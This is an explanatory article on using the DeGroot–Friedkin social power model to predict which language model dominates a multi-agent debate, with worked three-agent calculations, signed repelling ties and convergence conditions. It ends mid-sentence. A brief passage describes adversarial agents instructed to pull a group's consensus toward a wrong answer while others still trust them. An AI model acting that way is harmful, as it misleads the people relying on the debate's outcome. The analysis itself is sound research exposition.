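# DeGroot–Friedkin social power as a predictor of which model dominates a multi-agent debate with antagonistic agents

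## What a multi-agent debate is and what social power measures

The DeGroot–Friedkin model is a mathematical model of how influence shifts in a group that discusses one question after another. It starts from a table of who listens to whom and calculates each member's social power, which is the weight of that member's starting opinion in the group's final conclusion. Sociologists and control engineers developed it for human groups such as committees and firms. Since 2023, researchers have also been putting large language models into groups, where several of them answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. It matters which language model has the most influence on the others, because it may not have the right answer.

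*Signed DeGroot–Friedkin Dynamics with Interdependent Topics* (Luan, Razaq and colleagues, 2026) extends the DeGroot–Friedkin model to groups with some negative ties, where one member's opinion moves away from another's instead of toward it. The extended model might therefore predict which agent will dominate a debate that includes antagonistic agents. Nobody appears to have fitted it to a debate between language models, so the evidence comes from tests of its individual assumptions, some on language models and some on people.

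### The debate procedure

In a multi-agent debate, an agent is one running copy of a language model with its own instructions and its own record of the conversation. The agents may be copies of one model or different models. If they are all copies of one model, we can ask which copy dominates, but not which model.

The procedure goes back to two papers from May 2023. In one of them, *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), each agent first answered the question alone. A program then pasted the other agents' answers into each agent's next prompt and asked for an updated response. Each such exchange is a round, and the debate continues until the agents agree or the rounds run out. Because of the cost, most experiments used three agents and two rounds. On arithmetic expressions with six two-digit numbers, a single agent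 got 67.0 percent right, a majority vote among agents that never communicated got 69.0 percent, and the debate got 81.8 percent, so the exchange itself improved accuracy. In some debates, the group reached the right answer even though every agent began with a wrong one. Debates usually ended in agreement, but this was not guaranteed.

The other paper, *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2023), gave the agents opposing roles. Liang and colleagues worried that a model reflecting on its own answer tends to stick with it, right or wrong, so they set up two debaters and a judge. They instructed the negative side to disagree with the affirmative side and give reasons, so some antagonism by instruction has been part of the method from the beginning. After each round the judge decided whether a correct answer had emerged; if none had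 by the last round, the judge extracted one from the record. On 200 arithmetic questions whose obvious answers were wrong, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 26.0 to 37.0 percent. A moderate level of opposition worked best.

Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies collected by July 2025 and found no accepted definition of a debate. They found that in the usual design, every agent sees every other agent's messages word for word, memory is short, and a vote decides the answer. Few researchers had compared this design with alternatives before adopting it. The design is useful for studying influence because the communication network favours no agent, so any difference in power has to come from how much each agent lets the others' messages change its answer.

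*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) separates two purposes of debate. In debate for oversight, a judge uses competing arguments to assess answers that it could not produce or check unaided. In debate for answer generation, the agents revise their answers to improve the joint result, and the averaging models below describe this kind. *MADA-RL* (2026) uses this kind of debate in training as well, to teach small models to critique earlier answers. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes growing use in policy, politics and city planning, where agents stand in for people with different interests and there is often no correct answer to check against.

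It is doubtful that multi-agent debate beats simpler methods. Several evaluations that Qian reviews found no reliable gain over one well-prompted model or over repeated independent sampling. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) link any gain partly to whether the agents that are competent on the question gain influence. If they are right, whether a debate is worth running depends in large part on how power is distributed among the agents.

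### Opinions as weighted averages

The calculations require opinions expressed as numbers. For a yes-or-no question, the natural choice is the probability an agent gives to "yes". For a multiple-choice question, it is a list of probabilities, one per option, and the same arithmetic applies to each option separately.

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the basic rule in 1974, building on earlier work by the psychologist John French. In every round, each agent's new opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions, its own included:

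$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j. Each agent's weights add up to 1, and the weight it gives to its own current opinion, $w_{ii}$, is its self-weight.

Take two agents. A has a self-weight of 0.8 and gives B the remaining 0.2. B has a self-weight of 0.6 and gives A 0.4. A starts out 90 percent sure of "yes" and B only 30 percent. After one round A stands at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and B at 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. Continuing in the same way:

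| Round | A's opinion | B's opinion | ⅔ of A plus ⅓ of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9000 | 0.3000 | 0.7000 |
| 1 | 0.7800 | 0.5400 | 0.7000 |
| 2 | 0.7320 | 0.6360 | 0.7000 |
| 3 | 0.7128 | 0.6744 | 0.7000 |

The gap between the two opinions shrinks to 40 percent of its size in each round, while the combination in the last column stays the same, so both agents converge to 0.7. This is a weighted average of their starting opinions, ⅔ × 0.9 + ⅓ × 0.3. The weights are the agents' social power, ⅔ for A and ⅓ for B. A has twice B's power because it puts half as much weight on the other agent's opinion as B does (0.2 against 0.4).

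The same method works for any number of agents. Their powers are a set of numbers, adding up to 1, that stays the same when multiplied by the table of weights. In the example, A's power must equal 0.8 times A's power plus 0.4 times B's. This set is called the left eigenvector of the table for eigenvalue 1. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, show that consensus follows if every self-weight is positive and at least one agent's opinion reaches all the others, directly or through intermediaries. In their three-agent example, the middle agent hears all three opinions, the outer agents hear only the middle agent and themselves, and each agent splits its weight evenly among the opinions it hears. The middle agent's power is 3/7, and each outer agent's is 2/7.

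Social power depends only on the weights, not on the starting opinions, so A still has ⅔ if the two agents swap opinions at the start. It also describes the long run, while real debates often stop after two rounds. After two rounds in the example, A's initial opinion makes up 72 percent of A's current opinion and 56 percent of B's. The average is 64 percent, close to the limit of 67 percent, but it would be much further off if both agents changed their opinions more slowly.

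### Stubbornness and reflected appraisal

Under DeGroot's rule an agent has no lasting attachment to where it began. After the first round its initial opinion matters only through the opinions it has already shaped. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen added a permanent pull, and Bause and colleagues write the resulting update for language models with three terms:

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\,\alpha_i\, b_i(t) + (1-\gamma_i)(1-\alpha_i)\sum_j r_{ij}\, b_j(t)$$

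The first term contains the agent's initial opinion $s_i$, the second its opinion from the previous round, and the third its peers' opinions. Stubbornness, γ, is the share that goes to the initial opinion in every round, and α divides the remainder between the agent's own previous opinion and those of its peers. The relative weights $r_{ij}$ are the shares of attention an agent gives to the others. They add up to 1 for each agent, with zero for itself, and together they form the interaction matrix, R. An agent with γ = 1 never changes its opinion. When γ is 0, the formula reduces to DeGroot's rule, with α as the self-weight.

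A high self-weight and a high γ both make an agent hard to shift, but self-weight only slows its movement, while stubbornness (γ) keeps pulling it back to its initial opinion. If A and B each have a γ of 0.5 and the rest of the example stays the same, they no longer agree, and A settles at 0.825 and B at 0.45. A's initial opinion accounts for 87.5 percent of A's final opinion and 25 percent of B's. For cases like this, Proskurnikov and Tempo follow Friedkin and define power as the average weight of an agent's initial opinion across the group's final opinions, which here is 56 percent for A and 44 percent for B.

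If only B is stubborn, the result is more extreme. Both agents finish at B's starting point of 0.3, and B has all the power. A stops moving only when it agrees with B, and B is pulled toward its starting point until it is back there. This holds whenever B's γ is above zero, but it can take a long time. With B's γ at 0.5, A is still at 0.708 after two rounds, so the agent with more long-run power may not be ahead when a short debate ends.

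*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini et al., 2026) reports that the Friedkin–Johnsen update describes ordinary debates among several families of language models surprisingly well. Du's team had earlier noticed, informally, that prompts that made agents more "stubborn" about their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers. Those prompts may have raised the self-weight or γ, or both, and we can't tell which from the length of the debates alone.

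Everything so far concerns a single issue, meaning one question that the group debates to the end. In *A Formal Theory of Reflected Appraisals in the Evolution of Power*, Friedkin (2011) linked issues through reflected appraisal, in which an agent's power over the outcome of one issue becomes its self-weight on the next. So the more an agent swayed the last decision, the less weight it gives to other agents in the next one.

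The DeGroot–Friedkin model combines DeGroot averaging within each issue with reflected appraisal between issues. The interaction matrix stays fixed, and only the self-weights change.

### Repelling and opposing ties

In the original theory, no weight is negative. Friedkin notes that where such work considers dislike at all, it maps it onto a scale from 0 to 1, so the lowest weight one member can give another is 0, which means ignoring them. A negative weight represents something stronger than ignoring. *Dynamics over Signed Networks* (Shi, Altafini and Baras, 2017) sets out two rules for negative weights, and the choice between them has large consequences.

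Opinions range from −1 (certain of "no") to +1 (certain of "yes"), with 0 for undecided. The listener is at 0.2, the speaker is at 0.6, and the tie between them has strength 0.25. An ordinary positive tie would move the listener a quarter of the way to the speaker, to 0.3.

A repelling tie moves the listener away from the speaker by a quarter of the gap between them:

1.25 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.1

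An opposing tie moves the listener a quarter of the way toward the reverse of the speaker's opinion, which is −0.6:

0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0

Both results lie below 0.2, so the rules look alike from this one update. If the listener starts at −0.8 instead, they move it in opposite directions. The opposing tie brings the listener slightly closer to the speaker, to −0.75, because the target of −0.6 lies in that direction. The repelling tie pushes it away to −1.15, which is below the bottom of the scale.

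If a listener and a speaker both hold the opinion 0.6, a repelling tie has no effect because there is no gap between them, but an opposing tie moves the listener to 0.3. The weights under the repelling rule are 1.25 and −0.25, which add up to 1, so a group that has reached consensus stays there. We can then still ask how much each member contributed to that consensus, which is what social power measures. Under the opposing rule the weights add up to only 0.5. As Luan and colleagues summarise the theory, a connected group with opposing ties ends either in two camps with exactly opposite opinions or with every opinion at zero.

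Most earlier signed versions of the DeGroot–Friedkin model used opposing ties because the mathematics is easier. Luan and colleagues use repelling ties. Some entries of their interaction matrix are negative, but each agent's relative weights still add up to 1. Opinions are then no longer guaranteed to settle, and do so only when the negative weights meet certain conditions.

### Two meanings of antagonism

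People who write about antagonistic agents in debates may have either of two quite different situations in mind.

One kind of antagonistic agent is the adversarial agent, which is instructed to win the others over to a chosen answer, usually a wrong one. Its aims are hostile, but the other agents do not know this and still give its messages positive weight, which is what makes it dangerous. Abedini and colleagues analyse how a single agent of this kind can capture a group's consensus. The ordinary Friedkin–Johnsen update can describe such an agent without negative numbers, by giving it a γ near 1 and neighbours that weight its messages heavily.

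In the other situation, the listener is antagonistic. It reads a message and moves away from it, perhaps because it distrusts the speaker, who may be honest. Only a signed model can represent this repelling tie. Extra attention from the others helps an adversarial agent, whereas a stronger repelling tie pushes the listener further from whatever the speaker proposes.

A hostile prompt does not by itself create either situation. Qian had committees of two or three language models discuss 50 opinion questions, with each reply written under a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction. The hostile instruction was to stress-test the other side's position. Depending on the committee, between 70.7 and 96.3 percent of replies reported strong agreement under friendly instructions, compared with 9.5 to 19.3 percent under hostile ones. Yet across all tones, members ended with the option they had started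 with in 92.2 to 96.6 percent of comparisons. A repelling tie would move the listener away from the speaker, and there was very little movement in any direction. On questions like these, hostile replies from a model look more like a weight near zero than a negative one. An experimenter who wants to establish a negative tie therefore has to track the listener's position as well as the tone of the reply.

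### What it means to dominate

The measure of dominance closest to the theory is social power itself, the weight of an agent's initial opinion in the outcome. Bause and colleagues apply the same idea to language models when they express the group's final belief as a weighted average of the initial beliefs. These weights can't be read directly from a transcript, so they have to be estimated by fitting the update rule to how the opinions moved.

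An easier way to measure influence is to count how often agents move toward another agent's position. Pitre and colleagues credit an agent each time another agent moves closer to the stance it held in the previous round, and give more credit if the agent that moved justified the change well. On multiple-choice questions, an agent gets credit when another agent adopts its answer from the previous round. They then convert the credits to shares and calculate how concentrated the shares are, on a scale from 0 (all agents have equal influence) to 1 (one agent has all of it).

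The two measures can give different results because the count records whether an agent moved but not how far. In the DeGroot example, A and B move toward each other in every round. If opinions can take any value and both agents justify theirs equally well, each earns the same credit, so the count shows them as equal even though A has twice B's power.

Counting switches of the final answer can also mislead. Suppose A starts at 0.6 and B at 0.2, with the same weights as before. They reach a consensus of 0.47, just under one half, so A has switched from "yes" to "no". By a count of conversions B has won, although A's opinion carried two thirds of the weight. A final vote has the same problem, because it records only which side of one half each agent is on.

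A third possibility is to ask only for the agents' rank order. This is less informative than the weights but less sensitive to errors in estimating them, and it is the DeGroot–Friedkin model's clearest prediction. The prediction uses each agent's centrality, which is calculated from the interaction matrix R and is high when the other agents, especially the more central ones, give that agent a lot of weight. The centrality scores are the entries of the left eigenvector of R for eigenvalue 1, scaled to add up to 1. Jia, MirTabatabaei and colleagues (2015), in *Opinion Dynamics and the Evolution of Social Power in Influence Networks*, proved that over a long series of issues the ranking by social power comes to match the ranking by centrality, whatever self-weights the group began with, and that power tends to concentrate in the top-ranked agents. Luan and colleagues show that under their conditions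 the same order holds with repelling ties, except where one agent ends up with all the power.

The model predicts the agents' weights, and therefore their ranks. Predicting how many agents will be persuaded also requires their starting opinions. The model can predict the dominant agent in advance only if the interaction matrix is known before the debate and remains accurate throughout.

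## A cooperative three-agent debate, calculated

Suppose we do know the interaction matrix, and none of its weights is negative. The DeGroot–Friedkin model then gives each agent's power through arithmetic short enough to do by hand. The following matrix R, with illustrative numbers, describes three agents:

| Listener | Weight on agent 1 | Weight on agent 2 | Weight on agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
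| Agent 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Agent 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The three agents differ only in how they divide their attention. Agent 1 splits its attention evenly between the other two. Agents 2 and 3 each give somewhat more attention to agent 1 than to each other, perhaps because agent 1 writes clearer explanations.

### The first debate

R leaves out the agents' self-weights. From here on, $x_i$ stands for these and no longer for opinions. Agent i gives its own opinion the weight $x_i$ and spreads the remaining $1-x_i$ over the others in the proportions of R. Jia and colleagues write the full table of weights as

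$$W = \mathrm{diag}(x) + (I - \mathrm{diag}(x))\,R$$

where diag(x) is a table with the self-weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is the same kind of table with ones on the diagonal.

Every agent begins with a self-weight of 1/3. Agent 1 gives each of the three opinions a weight of 1/3. Agent 2 gives agent 1 a weight of 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4, itself 1/3 and agent 3 the remaining 0.267. Agent 3 gives agent 1 a weight of 0.4, itself 1/3 and agent 2 the remaining 0.267.

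Suppose agent 1 initially gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and the other two agents each give it 0.3. After one round, agent 1 is at 0.467 and the others are at 0.5. After two rounds, they are at 0.489 and 0.487 respectively. All three eventually converge to 0.4875, a narrow "no".

Each agent's power over this result comes from its centrality. Agent 1's centrality equals 0.6 times agent 2's plus 0.6 times agent 3's. The three centralities sum to 1, so $r_1 = 0.6(1-r_1)$, which gives $r_1 = 0.6/1.6 = 0.375$. Agents 2 and 3 are interchangeable, so they split the rest equally, at 0.3125 each. Weighting the starting opinions by these centralities gives 0.375 × 0.8 + 0.625 × 0.3 = 0.4875, the consensus the rounds were approaching.

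In this first debate, power equals centrality, as it does whenever all agents have the same self-weight. Equal self-weights slow every agent's updates in the same proportion, so the agents' relative influence doesn't change. With self-weights of 0.8, the agents would still end at 0.4875, but after two rounds agent 1 would be at 0.632 and the others at 0.401, so a debate that stopped there would be far from consensus.

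### How power in one debate sets the next

Because of reflected appraisal, the self-weights for the next issue are the left eigenvector of the current W. Jia and colleagues found a shortcut that avoids computing an eigenvector for every issue.

Write $p_j$ for agent j's power on the current issue. As in the example of A and B, it must equal the weighted sum of everyone's power:

$$p_j = x_j\,p_j + \sum_{i \neq j} p_i\,(1-x_i)\,r_{ij}$$

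Moving the first term on the right to the left-hand side gives

$$p_j\,(1-x_j) = \sum_{i \neq j} p_i\,(1-x_i)\,r_{ij}$$

The same product, power times $(1-x)$, now stands on both sides. Multiplying these products by R leaves them unchanged, and that is the condition that defines centrality. If every agent's opinion can reach every other agent, directly or through intermediaries, only one set of numbers meets the condition, apart from a common factor κ. Therefore $p_i(1-x_i) = \kappa r_i$, and the self-weights for the next issue are

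$$x_i^{\text{next}} = \kappa\,\frac{r_i}{1-x_i}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{\sum_j r_j/(1-x_j)}$$

The factor κ only makes the new self-weights add up to 1, and its value changes with each issue. The update depends on R only through the centralities, so two groups with different patterns of attention but the same centralities will go through the same changes in power if they start with the same self-weights.

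Dividing by $1-x_i$ concentrates power because it raises the result most for agents that already have a high self-weight. After the first debate, agent 1 has a self-weight of 0.375 and the others have 0.3125. The formula gives 0.375/0.625 = 0.6 for agent 1 and 0.3125/0.6875 = 0.4545 for each of the others. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.398, 0.301 and 0.301. The last column of the table shows where each debate would end if the agents started every question with opinions of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3.

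| Debate | Power of agent 1 | Power of agents 2 and 3, each | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.313 | 0.488 |
| 2 | 0.398 | 0.301 | 0.499 |
| 3 | 0.410 | 0.295 | 0.505 |
| 4 | 0.418 | 0.291 | 0.509 |
| 5 | 0.422 | 0.289 | 0.511 |
| 10 | 0.428 | 0.286 | 0.514 |
| Limit | 0.429 | 0.286 | 0.514 |

From the third debate on, the group answers "yes" where it first answered "no". The starting opinions and relative weights are the same, and only the self-weights have changed.

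None of this would happen with two agents. Each has only one other agent to listen to, so both have a centrality of ½, and Luan and colleagues point out that their self-weights then don't change. If A and B from the earlier DeGroot example adopted their powers of ⅔ and ⅓ as self-weights, they would keep those powers in every later debate.

### Where the power settles

The process stops when the new self-weights equal the old ones. Putting $x_i$ on both sides of the formula gives the equilibrium condition:

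$$x_i\,(1-x_i) = \kappa\,r_i$$

The self-weights 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7 satisfy this condition. For agent 1, 3/7 × 4/7 = 12/49, which is 32/49 times its centrality, 0.375. For each of the others, 2/7 × 5/7 = 10/49, which is 32/49 times its centrality, 0.3125. So κ is 32/49 for all three agents, and the limits in the table are exactly 3/7 and 2/7.

Agent 1's small lead has grown over repeated issues. Its centrality is 1.2 times that of each other agent, but its final power is 1.5 times theirs. The extra factor of 1.25 comes from the difference in openness, since agent 1 ends up giving 4/7 of its weight to others, while each of the other agents gives 5/7.

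The condition also shows why the final ranking follows centrality. Subtracting agent j's equation from agent i's gives

$$(x_i - x_j)(1 - x_i - x_j) = \kappa\,(r_i - r_j)$$

When three or more agents all have some power, any two of them hold less than the total. The second bracket is therefore positive, so the more central agent of any pair ends with more power, and equally central agents end with equal power. Three copies of one model that attend to each other equally would each end with a third of the power, so the DeGroot–Friedkin model predicts that none of them dominates.

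Jia and colleagues also show that repetition leaves agents whose centrality is above a threshold of 1 − κ with more power than their centrality, and those below it with less. The threshold here is 17/49, or about 0.347, and only agent 1 is above it.

In larger groups the effect can be modest. Jia and colleagues applied the formula to a network of 17 managers in an American manufacturing firm, based on who asked whom for advice. The most central manager had a centrality of 0.202 and a final power of 0.229, while the least central had 0.0022 and 0.0018. The manager who advised the most colleagues was not the most central, because centrality also depends on how influential those colleagues are. All these powers are simulated, so they illustrate the formula but do not test it.

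The full network had four more managers, whom nobody asked for advice. Their centrality and final power were zero. The same would be true of an agent in a debate if every other agent ignored its messages.

### Why no centrality exceeds one half

However much the others favour one agent, its centrality cannot be more than ½ as long as no weight is negative. The proof takes one line. Agent i's centrality is the sum of the other agents' centralities, each multiplied by the share of attention $r_{ji}$ that agent j gives to agent i. None of these shares can be greater than 1, so

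$$r_i = \sum_{j \neq i} r_j\,r_{ji} \;\le\; \sum_{j \neq i} r_j = 1 - r_i$$

and therefore $r_i \le ½$. Since all the centralities are positive, equality requires every $r_{ji}$ to be 1, meaning that all the other agents listen to agent i and to nobody else. This arrangement is called a star, with agent i at its centre. The centre can divide its own attention among the others in any way, as long as each gets some.

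The example gradually becomes a star as agents 2 and 3 give more of their attention to agent 1. Let a be the share that each gives to agent 1, with the rest going to the other. Agent 1 still splits its attention evenly between them. Solving the same equations for any a gives agent 1 a centrality of a/(1 + a) and a final power of a/(2 − a).

| Share a given to agent 1 | Power in the first debate, from equal self-weights | Power after many debates |
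|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.429 |
| 0.7 | 0.412 | 0.538 |
| 0.8 | 0.444 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.474 | 0.818 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

The bound applies to centrality, not power. With a share of 0.8, agent 1 has less than half the power in the first debate but eventually has two thirds. In the star, it ends up with all the power, and Jia and colleagues proved that this holds for the centre of any star.

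This takes many debates, though. Starting from equal self-weights, the centre of the three-agent star has a power of 1/2 in the first debate, 3/5 in the second, 2/3 in the third, and only 11/13 (85 percent) in the tenth.

The centre has full control only if the star is perfect. *Modification of Social Dominance in Social Networks* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2017) studies how to weaken a dominant centre by adding members or ties to a star. It finds that another member overtakes the centre if a new tie is strong enough. A weak tie may change little. In the table, agent 1 still keeps 82 percent of the power when agents 2 and 3 give each other a tenth of their attention.

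### Forgetting the starting self-weights

So far all agents have started with equal self-weights, but the main theorem of Jia and colleagues also covers other starting points. It applies to three or more agents with non-negative relative weights, where every agent's opinion can reach every other agent and the network is not a star. Under these conditions, exactly one equilibrium gives every agent some power. The group converges to it from any starting self-weights that add up to 1, unless one agent starts with all the weight.

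The proof takes the ratio of each agent's current self-weight to its equilibrium value. While the group is away from equilibrium, the largest ratio divided by the smallest falls with every issue. In the example, this quotient starts at 1.5, drops to 1.25 and then 1.14, and approaches 1.

Suppose agent 2 starts with a self-weight of 0.9 and the others with 0.05 each. Agent 2 has 81 percent of the power in the first debate, 69 percent in the second and 55 percent in the third. In the fifth it has 36.6 percent to agent 1's 36.1, and in the sixth agent 1 takes the lead. By the tenth debate the powers are 0.424, 0.289 and 0.288, close to the limits as before.

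If agent 2 started with a self-weight of exactly 1, it would never change its opinion. The others would eventually adopt that opinion, so agent 2's power would be 1 and its self-weight would stay at 1 for the next debate. If it started with any self-weight below 1, its advantage would eventually disappear.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of Social Power in Social Networks with Dynamic Topology*, proved that this forgetting is exponentially fast in networks other than the star. In the three-agent example, the distance to equilibrium eventually shrinks by about 40 percent with each issue. Jia and colleagues saw faster convergence in simulations of networks with 17 to 4,031 members, which came extremely close to equilibrium in four or five issues.

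The theorem, however, describes the long run. In the first five debates, the most central agent was not the dominant one, because agent 2's initial confidence mattered more than centrality. Predicting an early debate therefore requires the self-weights as well as R.

### One debate or many

If the agents start with equal self-weights, their power in the first debate equals r. DeGroot's rule gives this result without reflected appraisal. The DeGroot–Friedkin model adds the change in power from the first debate to the later ones, which in the example raises agent 1 from 0.375 to 0.429.

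If three language models debate a hundred unrelated questions and start afresh each time, the results may confirm that the most central agent has the most power, but they can't confirm reflected appraisal, because every debate is effectively the agents' first. Testing reflected appraisal requires the same agents to debate a series of questions with some record of how the earlier debates went.

A network close to a star would also help, because the predicted change is large there. With a share of 0.9, agent 1's power should rise from 0.47 in the first debate to 0.68 in the fifth. With a share of 0.6, it should rise by less than five percentage points over the same period, which would be easy to miss in noisy data.

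The model also assumes that the group finishes each debate before anyone's self-weight changes. *Opinion Dynamics and Social Power Evolution* (Jia, Friedkin and Bullo, 2019) drops this assumption and lets self-weights change at the same pace as opinions. In this version, self-weights could begin to shift within a single debate, though two or three rounds would leave little time for it. If every agent's opinion can reach every other agent, the long-run behaviour is the same as in the original model.

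### What the calculation assumes

The calculation depends on three assumptions, and each could fail for language models.

1. The outcome is a mixture of the initial opinions. From starting points of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3, no set of non-negative powers can produce a consensus of 0.9 or 0.2. The formula has no place for an argument that gives every agent a reason to go beyond where any of them began. It also leaves out stubbornness. Friedkin's simulations with stubborn members showed an even stronger tendency for one member to take control, but Jia and colleagues did not claim that this holds in general.

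2. R is constant. Each agent divides its attention among the others in the same way in every round and on every issue, whatever they say and whoever is right. Ye and colleagues give the example of a government cabinet, where ministers defer to the defence minister on defence but not on social security. The same could happen among models that are good at different subjects. Starting self-weights are still forgotten if R changes between issues, but there is then no fixed ranking for the group to settle into.

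3. Power feeds back into self-weight. An agent must be able to tell how much it influenced the last outcome, and must then give the others correspondingly less or more weight. Jia and colleagues argue that people in small groups can usually see who shaped a decision, and Friedkin, Jia and Bullo (2016), in *A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power*, present evidence from small human groups. A language model that keeps no record of earlier debates has no information from which to make the adjustment. Even with a full record, it might not become less open to the others after winning an argument.

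## The same debate with one repelling tie

Now suppose that agent 2 moves away from whatever agent 3 proposes, while agents 1 and 3 keep the same relative weights. Agent 2's relative weight on agent 3 becomes negative. The model's prediction then depends on whether that negative weight represents an opposing tie or a repelling one.

### What opposing ties rule out

Two teams extended reflected appraisal to hostile groups in 2020. Luan and colleagues classify the ties in both models as opposing, meaning that they pull a listener toward the reverse of the speaker's opinion. *Evolution of Self-confidence in Opinion Dynamics over Signed Network* (Bhowmick and Panja, 2020) allows negative weights but requires the absolute values of each agent's weights to add up to 1. No agent can then end a round with a more extreme opinion than the most extreme one it heard, so opinions can't grow without limit.

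Bhowmick and Panja also assume that the group is structurally balanced, so it splits into two camps with only positive ties inside each camp and only negative ties between them. Reversing the sign of every opinion in one camp then turns the antagonistic debate into an ordinary cooperative one.

We put agents 1 and 2 in one camp and agent 3 in the other. The weights keep their sizes, but every weight between the camps becomes negative. On the scale from −1 to +1, the starting probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3 become 0.6, −0.4 and −0.4. Agents 1 and 2 end at 0.225 and agent 3 at −0.225. Ignoring signs, the agents' powers are 0.375, 0.3125 and 0.3125, and over many debates they approach 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. These are the same numbers as in the friendly group. Bhowmick and Panja use the size of an agent's power as its next self-weight, on the grounds that self-confidence can't be negative, so the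 signs don't affect the update.

Xue, Hirche and Cao (2020), in *Evolution of social power over influence networks containing antagonistic interactions*, likewise found that the effect of initial self-weights fades exponentially fast and that only the network of appraisals determines power in the long run.

When the agents split cleanly into two opposing camps, hostility changes what they end up believing but not which of them has the most power. Social power is an even worse fit for a debate with a single hostile listener. If agent 2's weight on agent 3 is the only negative one, the group isn't balanced, because agent 1 has positive ties with both. All three opinions then shrink to zero wherever they start, so no agent influences the outcome.

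### Agent 2 moves away from agent 3

With repelling ties, each agent's relative weights, including any negative ones, still add up to 1. In this example, agent 2's row in the interaction matrix changes from 0.6 on agent 1 and 0.4 on agent 3 to 1.2 and −0.2, while the other two rows stay the same. The weight on agent 1 has to exceed 1 to offset the negative weight on agent 3.

A weight of 1.2 looks odd, but it has a simple reading. Write $y_1$ and $y_3$ for the opinions of agents 1 and 3. The part of agent 2's update that comes from its peers is

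$$1.2\,y_1 - 0.2\,y_3 = y_1 + 0.2\,(y_1 - y_3)$$

Agent 2 aims past agent 1's opinion, away from agent 3's, by a fifth of the gap between the two. If agents 1 and 3 agree, agent 2 aims for their shared opinion.

This also means the model needs at least three agents to include any hostility. With only two, each agent has a single relative weight, which must be 1, so the model can't represent a debate between two antagonistic agents.

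This debate starts from the same opinions as before (0.8, 0.3 and 0.3), with equal self-weights. After one round, agent 2's opinion is 0.70, compared with 0.50 in the cooperative group. The group eventually agrees on 0.548, a narrow "yes", while the cooperative group's first debate ended in a narrow "no".

The formula can produce opinions above 1, which are impossible as probabilities. For example, if agents 1 and 2 start at 0.9 and agent 3 at 0.1, agent 2's next opinion is 1.007. Anyone who applies the model to probabilities has to cap the results or use an unbounded scale, such as log-odds.

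The centralities come from the same kind of equations as in the cooperative case:

$$r_1 = 1.2\,r_2 + 0.6\,r_3, \qquad r_2 = 0.5\,r_1 + 0.4\,r_3, \qquad r_3 = 0.5\,r_1 - 0.2\,r_2$$

Together with the requirement that they add up to 1, these give 54/109, 35/109 and 20/109, or about 0.495, 0.321 and 0.183.

### When opinions still settle

These centralities are meaningful only if the group reaches a consensus, and repelling ties can prevent that. Shi and colleagues proved that repelling ties have a critical strength when every tie is equally strong in both directions and the positive ties connect the whole group. Below that strength, the group agrees on the plain average of the starting opinions, so everyone has the same power. Above it, opinions grow without limit from almost any starting point. Unequal power must therefore come from ties that are stronger in one direction than the other,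 as they are here.

For such groups, Luan and colleagues rely on two properties of the interaction matrix, the first of which is eventual stochasticity. Raising R to the second, third or fourth power traces influence that passes through chains of two, three or four steps. A signed matrix is eventually stochastic if each of its rows adds up to 1 and, from some power onward, all the entries are positive. In the example this happens from the sixth power onward. Agent 2 moves away from agent 3 directly, but it also hears agent 3's opinion through agent 1, and over many steps this indirect positive influence outweighs the direct negative one. In terms of eigenvalues, 1 must be strictly larger in absolute value than all the others, and all the centralities must be positive.

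Eventual stochasticity concerns only R, but the weights in a debate also include self-weights, which change from one issue to the next. Luan and colleagues therefore add a condition called single-leader contractivity. It considers the case where one agent has a self-weight of 1, and so never changes its opinion, while all the others have a self-weight of 0. The others must converge on this leader, with disagreement shrinking by at least a fixed proportion every round. This must hold whichever agent leads, using the same measure of disagreement.

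The reason for looking at such extreme debates is that every ordinary debate is a mixture of them:

$$W = \sum_i x_i\,Q_i$$

Here $Q_i$ is the table of weights when agent i is the immovable leader, and $x_i$ is agent i's actual self-weight. If disagreement, measured the same way throughout, shrinks under each $Q_i$, it also shrinks under any mixture of the $Q_i$. The group then reaches consensus for any self-weights that reflected appraisal produces.

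For the three agents, a suitable measure is

$$(y_1 - y_3)^2 + 0.4\,(y_2 - y_3)^2$$

The condition holds even if agent 2's weight on agent 3 falls to −0.3, with a weight of 1.3 on agent 1. One round then leaves at most 90 percent of the disagreement if agent 1 is the leader, 77 percent if agent 2 is, and 68 percent if agent 3 is. With −0.2, the disagreement shrinks at least as fast, so the condition holds there too.

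The condition would fail at a weight of −1. If agent 3 never moved, each round would put agent 2 twice as far from agent 3 as agent 1 had been, and agent 1 half as far from agent 3 as agent 2 had been. The doubling and halving cancel, so the disagreement would never disappear. Agent 3's centrality also reaches zero at this weight.

### Three possible outcomes

Under these conditions, Luan and colleagues show that the update formula from the cooperative model still holds, with centralities calculated from the signed matrix. They then prove that the group ends in one of three ways:

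- **No majority:** no agent has more than half the power.
- **A majority leader:** one agent has more than half, but the others keep some.
- **Complete dominance:** one agent has all the power. This happens whenever its centrality is ½ or more.

If the highest centrality is below ½, a short calculation separates the other two cases. Take every agent except the most central one, and add up

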